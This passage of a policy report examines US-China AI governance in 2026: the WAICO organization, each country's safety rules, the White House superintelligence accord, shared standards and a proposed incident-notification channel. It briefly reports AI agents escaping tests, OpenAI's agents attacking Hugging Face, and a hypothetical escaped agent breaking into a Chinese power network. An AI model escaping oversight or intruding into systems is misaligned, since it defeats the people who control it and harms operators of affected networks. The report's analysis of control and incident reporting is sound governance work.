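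Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres watched the signing. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to China's state broadcaster, and by November the organization had 38 founding members.

| Region | Among the first signatories | Signed on 30–31 July |
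|---|---|---|
| Africa | Cameroon, Ethiopia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarizes the agreement in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes AI cooperation and global AI governance. It is meant to help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction." *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technologies and services and safe, ethical AI among WAICO's objectives.

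The ministry's summary leaves out how members will vote, who will pay and how many countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The voting rules could matter more than the stated purposes. If a majority could adopt a technical standard, China and its closest partners might be able to pass one over other members' objections, but if every decision needed consensus, any member could block it.

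Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) names two other texts the conference produced, an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan and an International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan. It also says that 102 countries and international organizations sent representatives. Many of them evidently had not joined WAICO.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (decision republished by Beijing Daily). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it and would work to bring WAICO into operation (Xinhua). Guo said the organization would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. Guo announced no director, budget or opening date, and did not mention testing models or writing safety standards. The role Guo outlined is narrower than the rule-setting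 Xi had described a year earlier, so WAICO may resemble a development agency more than a regulator in its first years.

WAICO is also in tension with China's support for the UN. In 2023 Beijing wanted governments to discuss an AI institution inside the UN framework, but three years later it founded one outside the UN system (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). Going outside the UN has practical advantages for Beijing. The United States can obstruct a UN body but has no vote on a treaty among other countries, and the government that proposes a treaty usually writes the first draft. Guterres's presence at the signing suggests that the UN's leadership was at least willing to accept the new body.

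### Why free models help

A government that uses a closed American model usually rents it over the internet, and the company or Washington can cut off the service. An open-weight model can run on the government's own computers. Local engineers can adapt it to their language, and officials can keep sensitive data at home. Chinese companies publish many of the best such models, so Beijing can offer other governments a practical benefit as well as calls for equality. In Shanghai, Xi urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing." Moonshot announced its powerful Kimi K3 model at about the same time, and DigiChina's editors thought the timing looked coordinated.

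Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, sees the popularity of these models as a rare chance for China to make other countries dependent on its technology, especially since they lack cheap, open American alternatives. These countries would be less dependent than if they rented access to a model, because nobody can recall published weights. China would have to gain influence later, through upgrades, chips and cloud services, or through engineers trained on Chinese tools.

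People other than Chinese diplomats also support the offer. Guterres praised Chinese developers' open models as valuable for the world, according to Caixin Global (2026). Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Security Council in September how the company had defended itself when OpenAI's models attacked it. Roytburg reports that Hugging Face's team fought the attack with an open model from China because safeguards on closed American models blocked the team from using those models.

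China may not keep giving its best models away. Schaefer notes that frontier models are becoming so expensive to train that Chinese companies will be tempted to sell access instead, and that more powerful open models also carry more risk. Arcesati mentions media reports of possible restrictions on access to Chinese open models, perhaps for safety or to stop know-how from leaking abroad. In his speech, Xi gave no sign of a retreat from openness yet. But if Beijing did restrict access, developing countries would have reason to ask how its policy differed from American export controls.

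### How other governments have responded

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's official account of the Shanghai conference, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026), reports that the visiting leaders "echoed the initiatives and steps proposed by President Xi." According to Caixin Global, they also made requests and offers of their own. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a WAICO office for Central Asia. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results, such as access to advanced models and computing power. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, wanted help against online fraud and human trafficking, and welcomed China's participation in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence across borders.

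Guterres called for affordable computing and for governance standards that countries would mutually recognize, covering how to test models, identify risks and assign liability. The UN's request for these standards comes closer to a shared safety standard than any other request made in Shanghai.

Some governments have taken up China's arguments elsewhere. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, which includes China and Russia, wants its members to coordinate rules and technical standards while respecting national sovereignty, as quoted in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. Pakistan told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology." Roytburg took this as criticism of American chip controls and of any rules favoring a few leading closed models over open ones.

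No major Western democracy was among WAICO's first members. Schaefer said in July that China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies had not been particularly successful. Schaefer considered this offer more attractive than most, but wanted to see a broader range of countries sign before believing that it was gaining support. Nine more countries have joined since. Vietnam and Georgia make the membership somewhat more varied, but the members still mostly use frontier models made elsewhere.

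### Differences within China

Several of China's leading scientists were warning about loss of control well before Xi used the term for AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term. In 2024 the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang and the policy scholar Xue Lan, who has chaired the Chinese government's expert committee on AI governance, wrote a paper in *Science* with Western colleagues. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* warned that humans could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems.

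Officials have generally put development first. A text on Fudan University's website describes the goal of an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035, then gives the usual formula that development and security are "like the two wings of a bird." Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, wrote for DigiChina that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged behind American ones. Leaders tended to mention safety last, if at all. But in July Xi gave it a prominent place, a few days after speaking about it at some length at a science conference.

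Lu suggests that Chinese leaders have more reason to address foreign worries now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier and competing for customers abroad. If so, commercial interests may explain the change in tone more than scientists' influence does. Lu leaves open whether action will follow. China still imposes only modest requirements on developers of general-purpose models, though Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

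A third group suspects that safety talk is a way to hold China back. State-backed media voiced this suspicion in September about an American executive's warnings. It draws on the official view of export controls, which China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarizes as an American attempt to preserve "technological hegemony." Someone who accepts that view would see a proposal to slow down as a request that China stop while it is still slightly behind. Yet Yuyuan Tantian, also linked to state media, defended incident reporting in October, arguing that without it nobody can build a record of cases or learn how the risks develop.

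The three views overlap, and Xi addressed all of them in his July speech, when he warned about loss of control, spoke at length about growth, and complained about countries that stretch the idea of national security. Which view prevails may depend on the proposal. Accident reporting is compatible with all three, while a cap on training would please some of the scientists and alarm almost everyone else.

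### Influence at little cost

Critics see two kinds of self-interest in Beijing's position. One is protecting state control. Chinese regulations require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values," and if every country may govern AI in its own way, foreigners have no standing to object to censorship or surveillance. The Chinese internet regulator's July 2026 initiative on AI agents has a section on respecting "diverse governance models." Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, doubts that Beijing would extend that respect to Taiwan, which is building a language model from its own government data and minority languages to depend less on Chinese models.

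The other is winning friends with small commitments. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in training and seminar programs over five years, or 1,000 a year for countries that hold most of the world's population. He also offered AI cooperation centers with six regional and international groups and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. These could be useful, but none would make a Chinese company test a model more carefully or delay a release. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) described the speech as a vision of AI diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance.

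Chinese officials reply that they are providing public goods, and that WAICO is open to any country. Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) stresses that WAICO gives the Global South more of a voice in AI governance. The 2023 initiative also opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. Small states can cite that principle against Beijing as well as Washington, but they would have little means of enforcing it.

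The reply is persuasive about representation. Countries that had no seat in earlier initiatives now have one, and it has value even though China wants influence. Washington also wants to spread its AI and standards abroad. The reply is weaker on safety, because training places and free models do little to restrain the companies that build the most dangerous systems. WAICO could answer the critics by adopting a safety rule that burdened a Chinese developer, which its published aims neither require nor rule out.

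## Do the two countries mean the same thing by a safety standard?

Treasury Secretary Bessent wants the two governments to compare ways of testing models, and Xi has called for closer coordination of technical standards, but they may have different things in mind. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The official bilingual edition of the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) translates it as "safety" in the title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the name of the committee that wrote it, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). A single Chinese *anquan* standard can cover stolen data, runaway agents and forbidden political opinions. American officials tend to treat these as separate subjects, and they have become wary of the word "safety". In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation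 (CAISI).

### What Washington asks of developers

The oldest of the current American texts is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It is a voluntary guide for any organization that builds or uses AI, and it divides risk management into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (find out where a system could do harm), measure (test for those harms) and manage (reduce them, and keep monitoring the system after release). It sets no threshold that a system must meet, so two companies could both follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model.

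CAISI, which is part of NIST, tests companies' models under voluntary agreements, concentrating on abilities that matter for national security, such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. It also tests foreign models. In September 2025 it reported that agents running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. CAISI also counted how often DeepSeek's models repeated what it considered misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, so American testers look at political content too.

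On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that moved the government closer to testing models before release. According to the law firm Armstrong Teasdale's *White House Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), three cabinet secretaries must set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. Fortune (2026) reported that the government would have only 30 days to review a system. Trump had declined to sign an earlier version in May because he feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as a turn toward evaluation before deployment, after earlier measures meant mainly to remove rules and promote exports. But taking part is voluntary, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly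 disclaims any power to license or preclear models.

The details of the review are confidential. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework behind it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). China cannot match a test it cannot read, but the US government has good reason to keep some of it secret, since the questions could help hackers.

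The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is public, but short. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

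1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies should make sure that models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
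4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding," but it creates no legal duties. It leaves open the possibility that Congress or regulators might eventually write the measures into law. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

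The Accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some in December, at a meeting with a government task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, gives them:

| What each company has promised | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
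| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene the board committee to review compliance | End of January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline. The standards due in January are internal to each company, so there could be six of them. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards and best practices, which may produce a single American text. Until it does, Washington has no standard of its own for frontier models that it could offer to share.

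The states have gone further. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. But in December 2025 Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI rules. The White House has also proposed a national framework that would override those rules without creating a new regulator, according to the summary in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), from AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Congress had not enacted the framework when AGORA collected the text in July.

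### What Beijing requires

China has binding rules with exact pass marks, but its officials wrote them for public chatbots. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer it to people in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the company must submit a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The measures exempt research and development that does not reach the public, so they would not have covered models like those from OpenAI and Anthropic that escaped from tests in 2026.

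In February 2024, TC260 set out what the assessment should contain. Its document lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values." A developer needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of another set that it should answer, so developers can't pass by making a model refuse everything. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025.

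China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require companies to put hidden labels in the metadata of AI-generated files, and to add visible or audible ones where people might mistake the content for real. Online platforms have to check for these labels.

China relies on TC260's advisory safety governance frameworks to address the dangers that most worry American laboratories. The first framework came out in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes version 2.0, from September 2025, as a significant evolution. Version 2.0 covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the worldwide spread of open models, and it introduces a way of grading risks. It also keeps the party's long-standing focus on "information content risks."

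TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. It worked with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* released"). The preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of accelerating its own improvement, and urges vigilance about whether it could advance beyond what people can foresee and control. One of the framework's five principles is preventing loss of control, and a long appendix covers the risks of AI agents. The framework also calls innovation the first priority, and Trump would presumably accept that ranking.

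The new version of the framework sorts risks into those inherent in AI, those that arise when people apply it, and secondary ones, such as effects on society. Xi used the terms "inherent" and "secondary" in Shanghai. In the first version, inherent risks came from models, algorithms and data, which supports Rebecca Arcesati's guess that Xi meant flaws in a model's design.

Other Chinese authorities issued rules in 2026. In May three agencies published a policy on AI agents, the first to treat them as something to govern in their own right, according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao describes three more measures from July, on AI ethics, agents and human-like chatbots, as a shift from broad principles to detailed rules. The Supreme People's Court has since advised judges that a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm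 only if it was at fault. But the official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as a system becomes more autonomous, according to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*.

### Five risks side by side

| Risk | United States | China | Who checks | Do the texts overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Voluntary: companies monitor hacking ability; classified federal benchmark | Advisory framework warns of automated attacks; chatbot rules mention malware | US: companies, their auditors, federal agencies. China: developers; CAC for public services | On the danger, yes; on the tests, hardly |
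| Biological weapons | Voluntary: companies monitor the risk; CAISI tests by agreement | Advisory framework covers weapons misuse | US: companies, auditors, CAISI. China: developers and state-linked institutes | On the danger, yes; on the tests, partly |
| Loss of control | Voluntary: companies monitor alignment and prevent unintended hacking | Advisory framework has a principle on it and guidance on agents | US: companies and auditors. China: mainly developers | In aim, yes; no common threshold |
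| Deepfakes | Binding ban on publishing sexual deepfakes of real people without consent; no general federal duty to label | Binding duty to label AI-generated content | US: prosecutors, Federal Trade Commission. China: CAC and platforms | Partly |
| Political content | Constitution protects most of it; rules on what federal agencies buy | Binding duty to uphold "core socialist values" | US: federal buyers. China: CAC | No |

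China's binding rules cover what a model tells or shows the public, while the United States has hardly any binding federal rules on models. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, both countries rely mainly on guidance or promises. That makes agreement easier in one respect, since neither government would have to repeal a law, but it also means neither has much practice enforcing rules on these risks.

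The two countries' texts on loss of control share a source, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. Both governments signed it, and it warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent," as quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). But CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) contrasts the American argument about whether frontier AI could threaten humanity with the view of most Chinese policymakers that AI is powerful but governable. If those policymakers are right, a standard should explain how to keep a system under control, but MIRI's researchers would want a standard that could also forbid building it.

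### A comparison of 44 documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to find common ground. The team collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, including government policies, company white papers and the papers that accompany new models. Bilingual researchers read the originals line by line and tagged 430 passages by the risk or type of rule discussed. Two authors then separately rated the overlap on each subject and settled their disagreements by discussion. They rated overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there was some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" if most of it diverged.

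| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; unexplainable decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; tests that simulate attacks |
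| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot projects |

The two countries agreed more on the risks than on how to address them. They agreed most on ordinary product quality, such as whether a system works reliably and whether users know what they are using.

The study's ratings describe what the documents discuss, but two countries can discuss the same danger and test for different things. Both mentioned chemical weapons. CAICT, a Chinese state-linked institute, put hazardous chemicals under "content security," next to gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 order on AI was concerned with how much a model would add to what a person could already do with the internet. If a tester asks a model how to make a nerve agent, the model passes under the Chinese approach if it refuses. Under the American approach, the tester checks whether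 a novice who uses the model for a month gets closer to a working weapon. A model might refuse the direct question and still help with a dozen innocent-looking steps. A weaker model might answer but get the chemistry wrong, so it would fail the Chinese test even though it would be of little use to a terrorist.

The two countries also differed about which models need oversight. Biden's order required developers to notify the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. In China, whether a service must register depends on its power to influence the public. A small chatbot with millions of users would have to register in China but would fall below the American threshold. A powerful model used only by a company's own engineers could be covered by Biden's order without having to register in China.

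The study has limits as a guide for negotiators. About 85 percent of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Nearly half of the Chinese passages came from companies. To some extent, then, Siddiqui and colleagues compared former American policy with the views of Chinese companies. They also did not calculate how often the two raters agreed before discussing a case.

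Events since 2024 would raise some of the ratings and lower others. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version of its 2024 chatbot standard and dropped them from a later draft, but the 2025 framework covers weapons misuse again. The Chinese court's fault-based approach to liability resembles American negligence law, so overlap on liability may no longer be weak. The countries have moved apart on registration because Washington dropped the reporting thresholds and has promised not to license models.

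### How international standards are made

The United States and China already write AI standards together, in a committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Two international standards organizations set it up in 2017, and it held its first meeting in Beijing the next year. Each country has one vote. A private nonprofit, the American National Standards Institute, represents the United States and also runs the committee's secretariat. China sends a government agency, the Standardization Administration of China. A standard usually takes about three years:

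1. A member proposes a subject. The work begins if enough members support it and several promise to send experts.
2. A working group of experts, many of them company engineers, writes a draft.
3. The national members comment on the draft, and the experts revise it until no important group still objects strongly.
4. The members vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
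5. ISO and IEC publish the standard and review it at least every five years.

No country has a veto, unlike in MIRI's proposed Executive Council. Countries are also not required to adopt the resulting standard, though world trade rules encourage governments to base their technical regulations on international standards.

Through this committee, both countries have helped write a common vocabulary for AI (ISO/IEC 22989), a description of how machine-learning systems work (23053), guidance on managing risk (23894) and a standard for managing AI within an organization (42001). China adopted the last of these as a national standard in 2024, and companies in both countries have obtained certificates under it. An auditor who grants a certificate has checked that the company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and keeps records, but has not established that any particular model is safe.

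Siddiqui and colleagues recommend more technical talks, in ISO or a new forum, on reliability, robustness and simulated attacks. The talks would cover only the safety of commercial products, not national security. Companies that sell abroad would benefit because they could prepare for one test instead of several. Excluding national security would probably keep the talks going, but it would also leave out most of what the incident channel is for. Three years is also a long time for frontier AI. Work that began when TC260 issued its chatbot rules in February 2024 would be ending about now.

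### What companies do in practice

Siddiqui and colleagues found that American laboratories published tests for dangerous capabilities, along with policies that tied the results to safeguards. Chinese companies knew about these tests, and Tencent cited them in a white paper. But Baichuan's published evaluations covered general ability and alignment, not dangerous capabilities. The gap has since narrowed. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk framework for frontier models that covers hacking, biological threats and loss of control. It sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that no model should cross.

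Another difference is the purpose of outside audits. American companies had promised independent testing even before the Accord, and part of its purpose is to catch problems a company would prefer to overlook. In China, an Alibaba white paper suggested using a neutral third party to make up for a shortage of staff at developers that could not do the evaluation themselves.

Moonshot, one of China's leading developers, tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing cyberattack material from its training. The model, released in October 2026, saw its score on a hacking test fall from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). That was still well above the previous model's score of 33 percent.

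The removal made the model fail about twice as often as it would have otherwise. But the model still scored almost two and a half times as high as its predecessor, probably because a model that gets better at programming also gets better at breaking into programs. K3.1 Pro would meet a standard that required developers to filter their training data, but a standard that set a maximum score on hacking tests might ban it, and American models as well.

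Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so anyone with enough computing power can train it on hacking material again. A company that keeps its model closed can refuse requests and close accounts. But these controls can also hinder defenders, as when American safeguards got in the way of Hugging Face's defense against OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect, modify and deploy them for defense. A shared limit on hacking ability would restrict defenders in both countries, but it would hurt the Chinese companies' business more, because they could not offer one version to trusted users and another to the public.

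A standard would also need to exempt most developers. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures quoted in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Thorbecke wants companies and researchers in the two countries to have direct channels for sharing safety information. They might develop a useful test sooner than officials could, if the companies' lawyers allowed the sharing.

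### Where to begin

The social media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) proposes starting with shared risk categories and grades. It argues that if the two sides define "major risk" differently, they cannot coordinate on anything that depends on the definition. China would bring a draft to this discussion, because version 3.0 of the framework has an appendix on grading. Version 2.0 graded a risk by the AI system's level of intelligence and the setting and scale of its use. An experimental agent that broke out of a laboratory would rate high on intelligence and low on scale. Americans, who look mainly at what a model can do, might give it the highest grade at once.

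To find out how much they disagree, the two sides could each grade the same twenty published incidents and compare the results. Neither would have to share secrets or pass a law, and the list of disagreements would be useful even if they never settled on a common scale. But grades do not oblige anyone to act. Two governments could agree that a model's escape was a "major" risk and still disagree about whether the developer should stop using the model.

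In a November article for Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri called the incident channel a good first step but pointed out that it is useful only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the natural next subject is what developers must do before they release a powerful system, but that an idea that has become official US policy stands in the way. The disclaimer in Trump's June order shows how little room there is for such requirements. Federal agencies can test a model if the company agrees, but they cannot make the company wait for permission to release it.

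The two governments could set duties for developers before release without requiring them to get permission. Each could ask developers to test for the same few dangers, record the results and name a person responsible for the decision to release. The Accord already calls for something similar in America, and Beijing could easily demand it through China's registration system. Both governments would still have to extend these duties to models that companies use internally, since an agent can escape before release.

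Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian in an interview that his state could try this first. He expects the federal government to move slowly and thinks California could build trust and a working system for others to copy. There is a precedent, since California has signed nonbinding climate memoranda with Chinese authorities. But under the Constitution, a state needs Congress's consent to make a binding agreement with a foreign country, and the White House wants to override the state laws that such a project would depend on.

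### What they could agree on now

The easiest standards to share are those that let each government run its own tests. A glossary and a trial set of risk grades would require almost nothing from either government. Each country could also accept the other's certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, though these provide little information about frontier models. Common methods for building sandboxes and for testing whether agents stay within their instructions would improve safety more, and engineers in both countries need them after the escapes of 2026.

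A shared format for hidden labels also looks possible. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest either bringing Chinese companies into the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that works on ways to trace a file's origin, or setting up a separate discussion with them. A commentator quoted by China Daily claims that China's labelling rules already match the best international practice. The two sides would have to limit what a label contains, because Chinese officials can use labels to trace content to the service that produced it, which would worry Americans who value anonymous speech. A label that identified a file as AI-generated, without identifying the user, should be acceptable to both.

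Tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons are a harder case. Both countries have reason to want them, and the subject is politically acceptable in both. But a good test includes questions that could be useful to a terrorist, and its results reveal what a model can do. The two sides could agree that every frontier developer should run such a test, and perhaps on its general design, without sharing the questions. Each would then have to trust the results the other reported.

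Other standards conflict with one political system or the other. Trump's order rules out requiring government approval before a model is released, though a later president could revoke it. Beijing would probably refuse to let independent foreign auditors examine its leading developers. For more than a decade, it kept American regulators from seeing the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York, until the threat of delisting led to a deal in 2022. A ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models would undercut China's offer to developing countries.

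The two countries differ most clearly on political content. American courts would almost certainly strike down a rule that made private chatbots support an official ideology. The Trump administration has a policy on "unbiased AI systems," set out in one of the orders summarized in Akin Gump's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI*, but it governs what federal agencies buy. The Communist Party will not give up control over what chatbots tell the Chinese public. A shared standard could leave the subject out, as the naval negotiators of 1972 left out submarines. A company that sold its model in both countries would then have to pass the common test and meet each government's other demands.

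## Could they watch for misuse together without exposing secrets?

A shared standard would apply before a developer releases a model. The incident channel is for accidents that happen anyway, and it requires each government to give its rival useful information when something has gone wrong. The government receiving a report would want to know how capable the model is, which software it broke into and how the developer noticed, but the government sending it would prefer to keep most of that secret.

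### From first sign to reply

Suppose again that an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and gets into a Chinese power company's network. A working channel would carry the news in about six steps:

1. Someone notices. It may be the developer, reading its own logs, or the power company, whose engineers see an intruder and do not know whose it is.
2. The developer tells the US government.
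3. American officials decide whether the event is serious enough to pass on.
4. A duty officer in Washington sends a short written message to a duty officer in Beijing.
5. Beijing confirms that the message has arrived and gives the details to the power company, whose engineers search for traces of the agent.
6. Beijing reports what they found, and the two sides stay in touch until both think the agent is gone.

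To help the engineers, the first message could briefly say when the agent got out, which networks it reached, whether it is still active and what network addresses to look for. The message should also state that no government ordered the intrusion. It could leave out the model's name, the test the model was taking and the instructions it had received.

Deciding what to tell Beijing about how the agent got in is harder. The power company needs to know which flaw to address. But if the flaw is in widely used software, describing it to a rival government before the maker has fixed it would give that government a way to attack other users. The sender could tell the maker first and, in the meantime, advise the power company to disconnect the affected machines.

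Governments have written rules like these before. In 1986, after the Soviet Union kept quiet about the Chernobyl disaster for more than two days, they agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Its members, including the United States and China, must promptly tell any country that might be affected what happened, when and where. The duty applies when radiation may cross a border and endanger people on the other side, which is a more precise trigger than "serious incident." A government gains little by hiding a nuclear accident, because other countries can detect the fallout with their own instruments, as Sweden did in 1986. An AI accident could be easier to hide, since clear evidence of it may exist only on the developer's computers.

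The closest precedent in form is less encouraging. In June 2013, Washington and Moscow agreed to warn each other of cyber incidents through the centers they already used for nuclear messages, which are staffed around the clock. The link was meant to prevent misunderstandings, but American officials reportedly first used it for a cyber matter in October 2016, to send Russia an accusatory warning against interfering in the presidential election.

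A written message to a duty desk does have one advantage over a call between ministers, in that it arrives even if a minister refuses the call, as China's defense minister did in February 2023.

### What the two governments have settled

| Question | Public position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| What triggers an alert? | The September texts refer only to "incidents," without a definition |
| Who sends it? | One government to the other; neither has named an agency |
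| How soon? | Bessent has promised swift notification; there is no deadline |
| What does it contain? | Nothing announced |
| What must the receiver do? | Nothing announced |

The governments have therefore agreed to create a government-to-government channel. American officials proposed a narrow trigger for it at the talks before the September summit. Alerts would cover AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Bessent has since spoken of any "serious incident" involving either side's models, which could be broader.

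*中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), a 2026 commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes a dispute over who decides what counts as a serious threat. It says Beijing wants reciprocity and does not want Washington to define the term alone. If each sender applied its own definition, Chinese officials could treat a leak of political material as an emergency and an escaped agent as routine, and American officials could do the opposite.

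The most detailed public list of open questions is still the one that Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), the account linked to Chinese state television, published in October. It covers what to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what happens if one side stays silent. Yuyuan Tantian added that the mechanism could not remain a verbal promise and that each of these points needed some binding force. That is a stronger demand than any Bessent has made in public. It also conflicts with the White House's view of the talks. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance."

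Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche raised a question that Yuyuan Tantian did not, about what the receiver of a notice owes the sender. He argued that the two countries lack shared criteria for sending a notice and a common understanding of how to respond to one. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument, a technical accident could still look like an attack without both. At the least, a receiver could promise to confirm that the message has arrived, preserve its own records of the event and not use the details for an attack of its own. It might also agree to keep the message out of the news for a few days, because companies and officials would report less if every admission became a headline.

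Whichever agencies run the channel will need technical staff. Bessent leads the dialogue for Washington, but the Treasury does not investigate computer break-ins. China's internet regulator and industry ministry have the technical knowledge, but they had only a supporting role in the 2024 talks. If engineers ran one end of the channel and diplomats the other, a diplomat who received a list of network addresses overnight would lose hours finding someone who could interpret it.

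Some accidents would start inside a government. Huxiu retells a CNN report of 18 September 2026 about an American military analyst who used an AI chatbot in the spring, during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report on the ship and found it baseless. CNN relied on four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. The talks began two days after CNN's story, and Huxiu suggests on that basis that the story prompted the September agreement. The timing is weak evidence, and neither government has linked the two.

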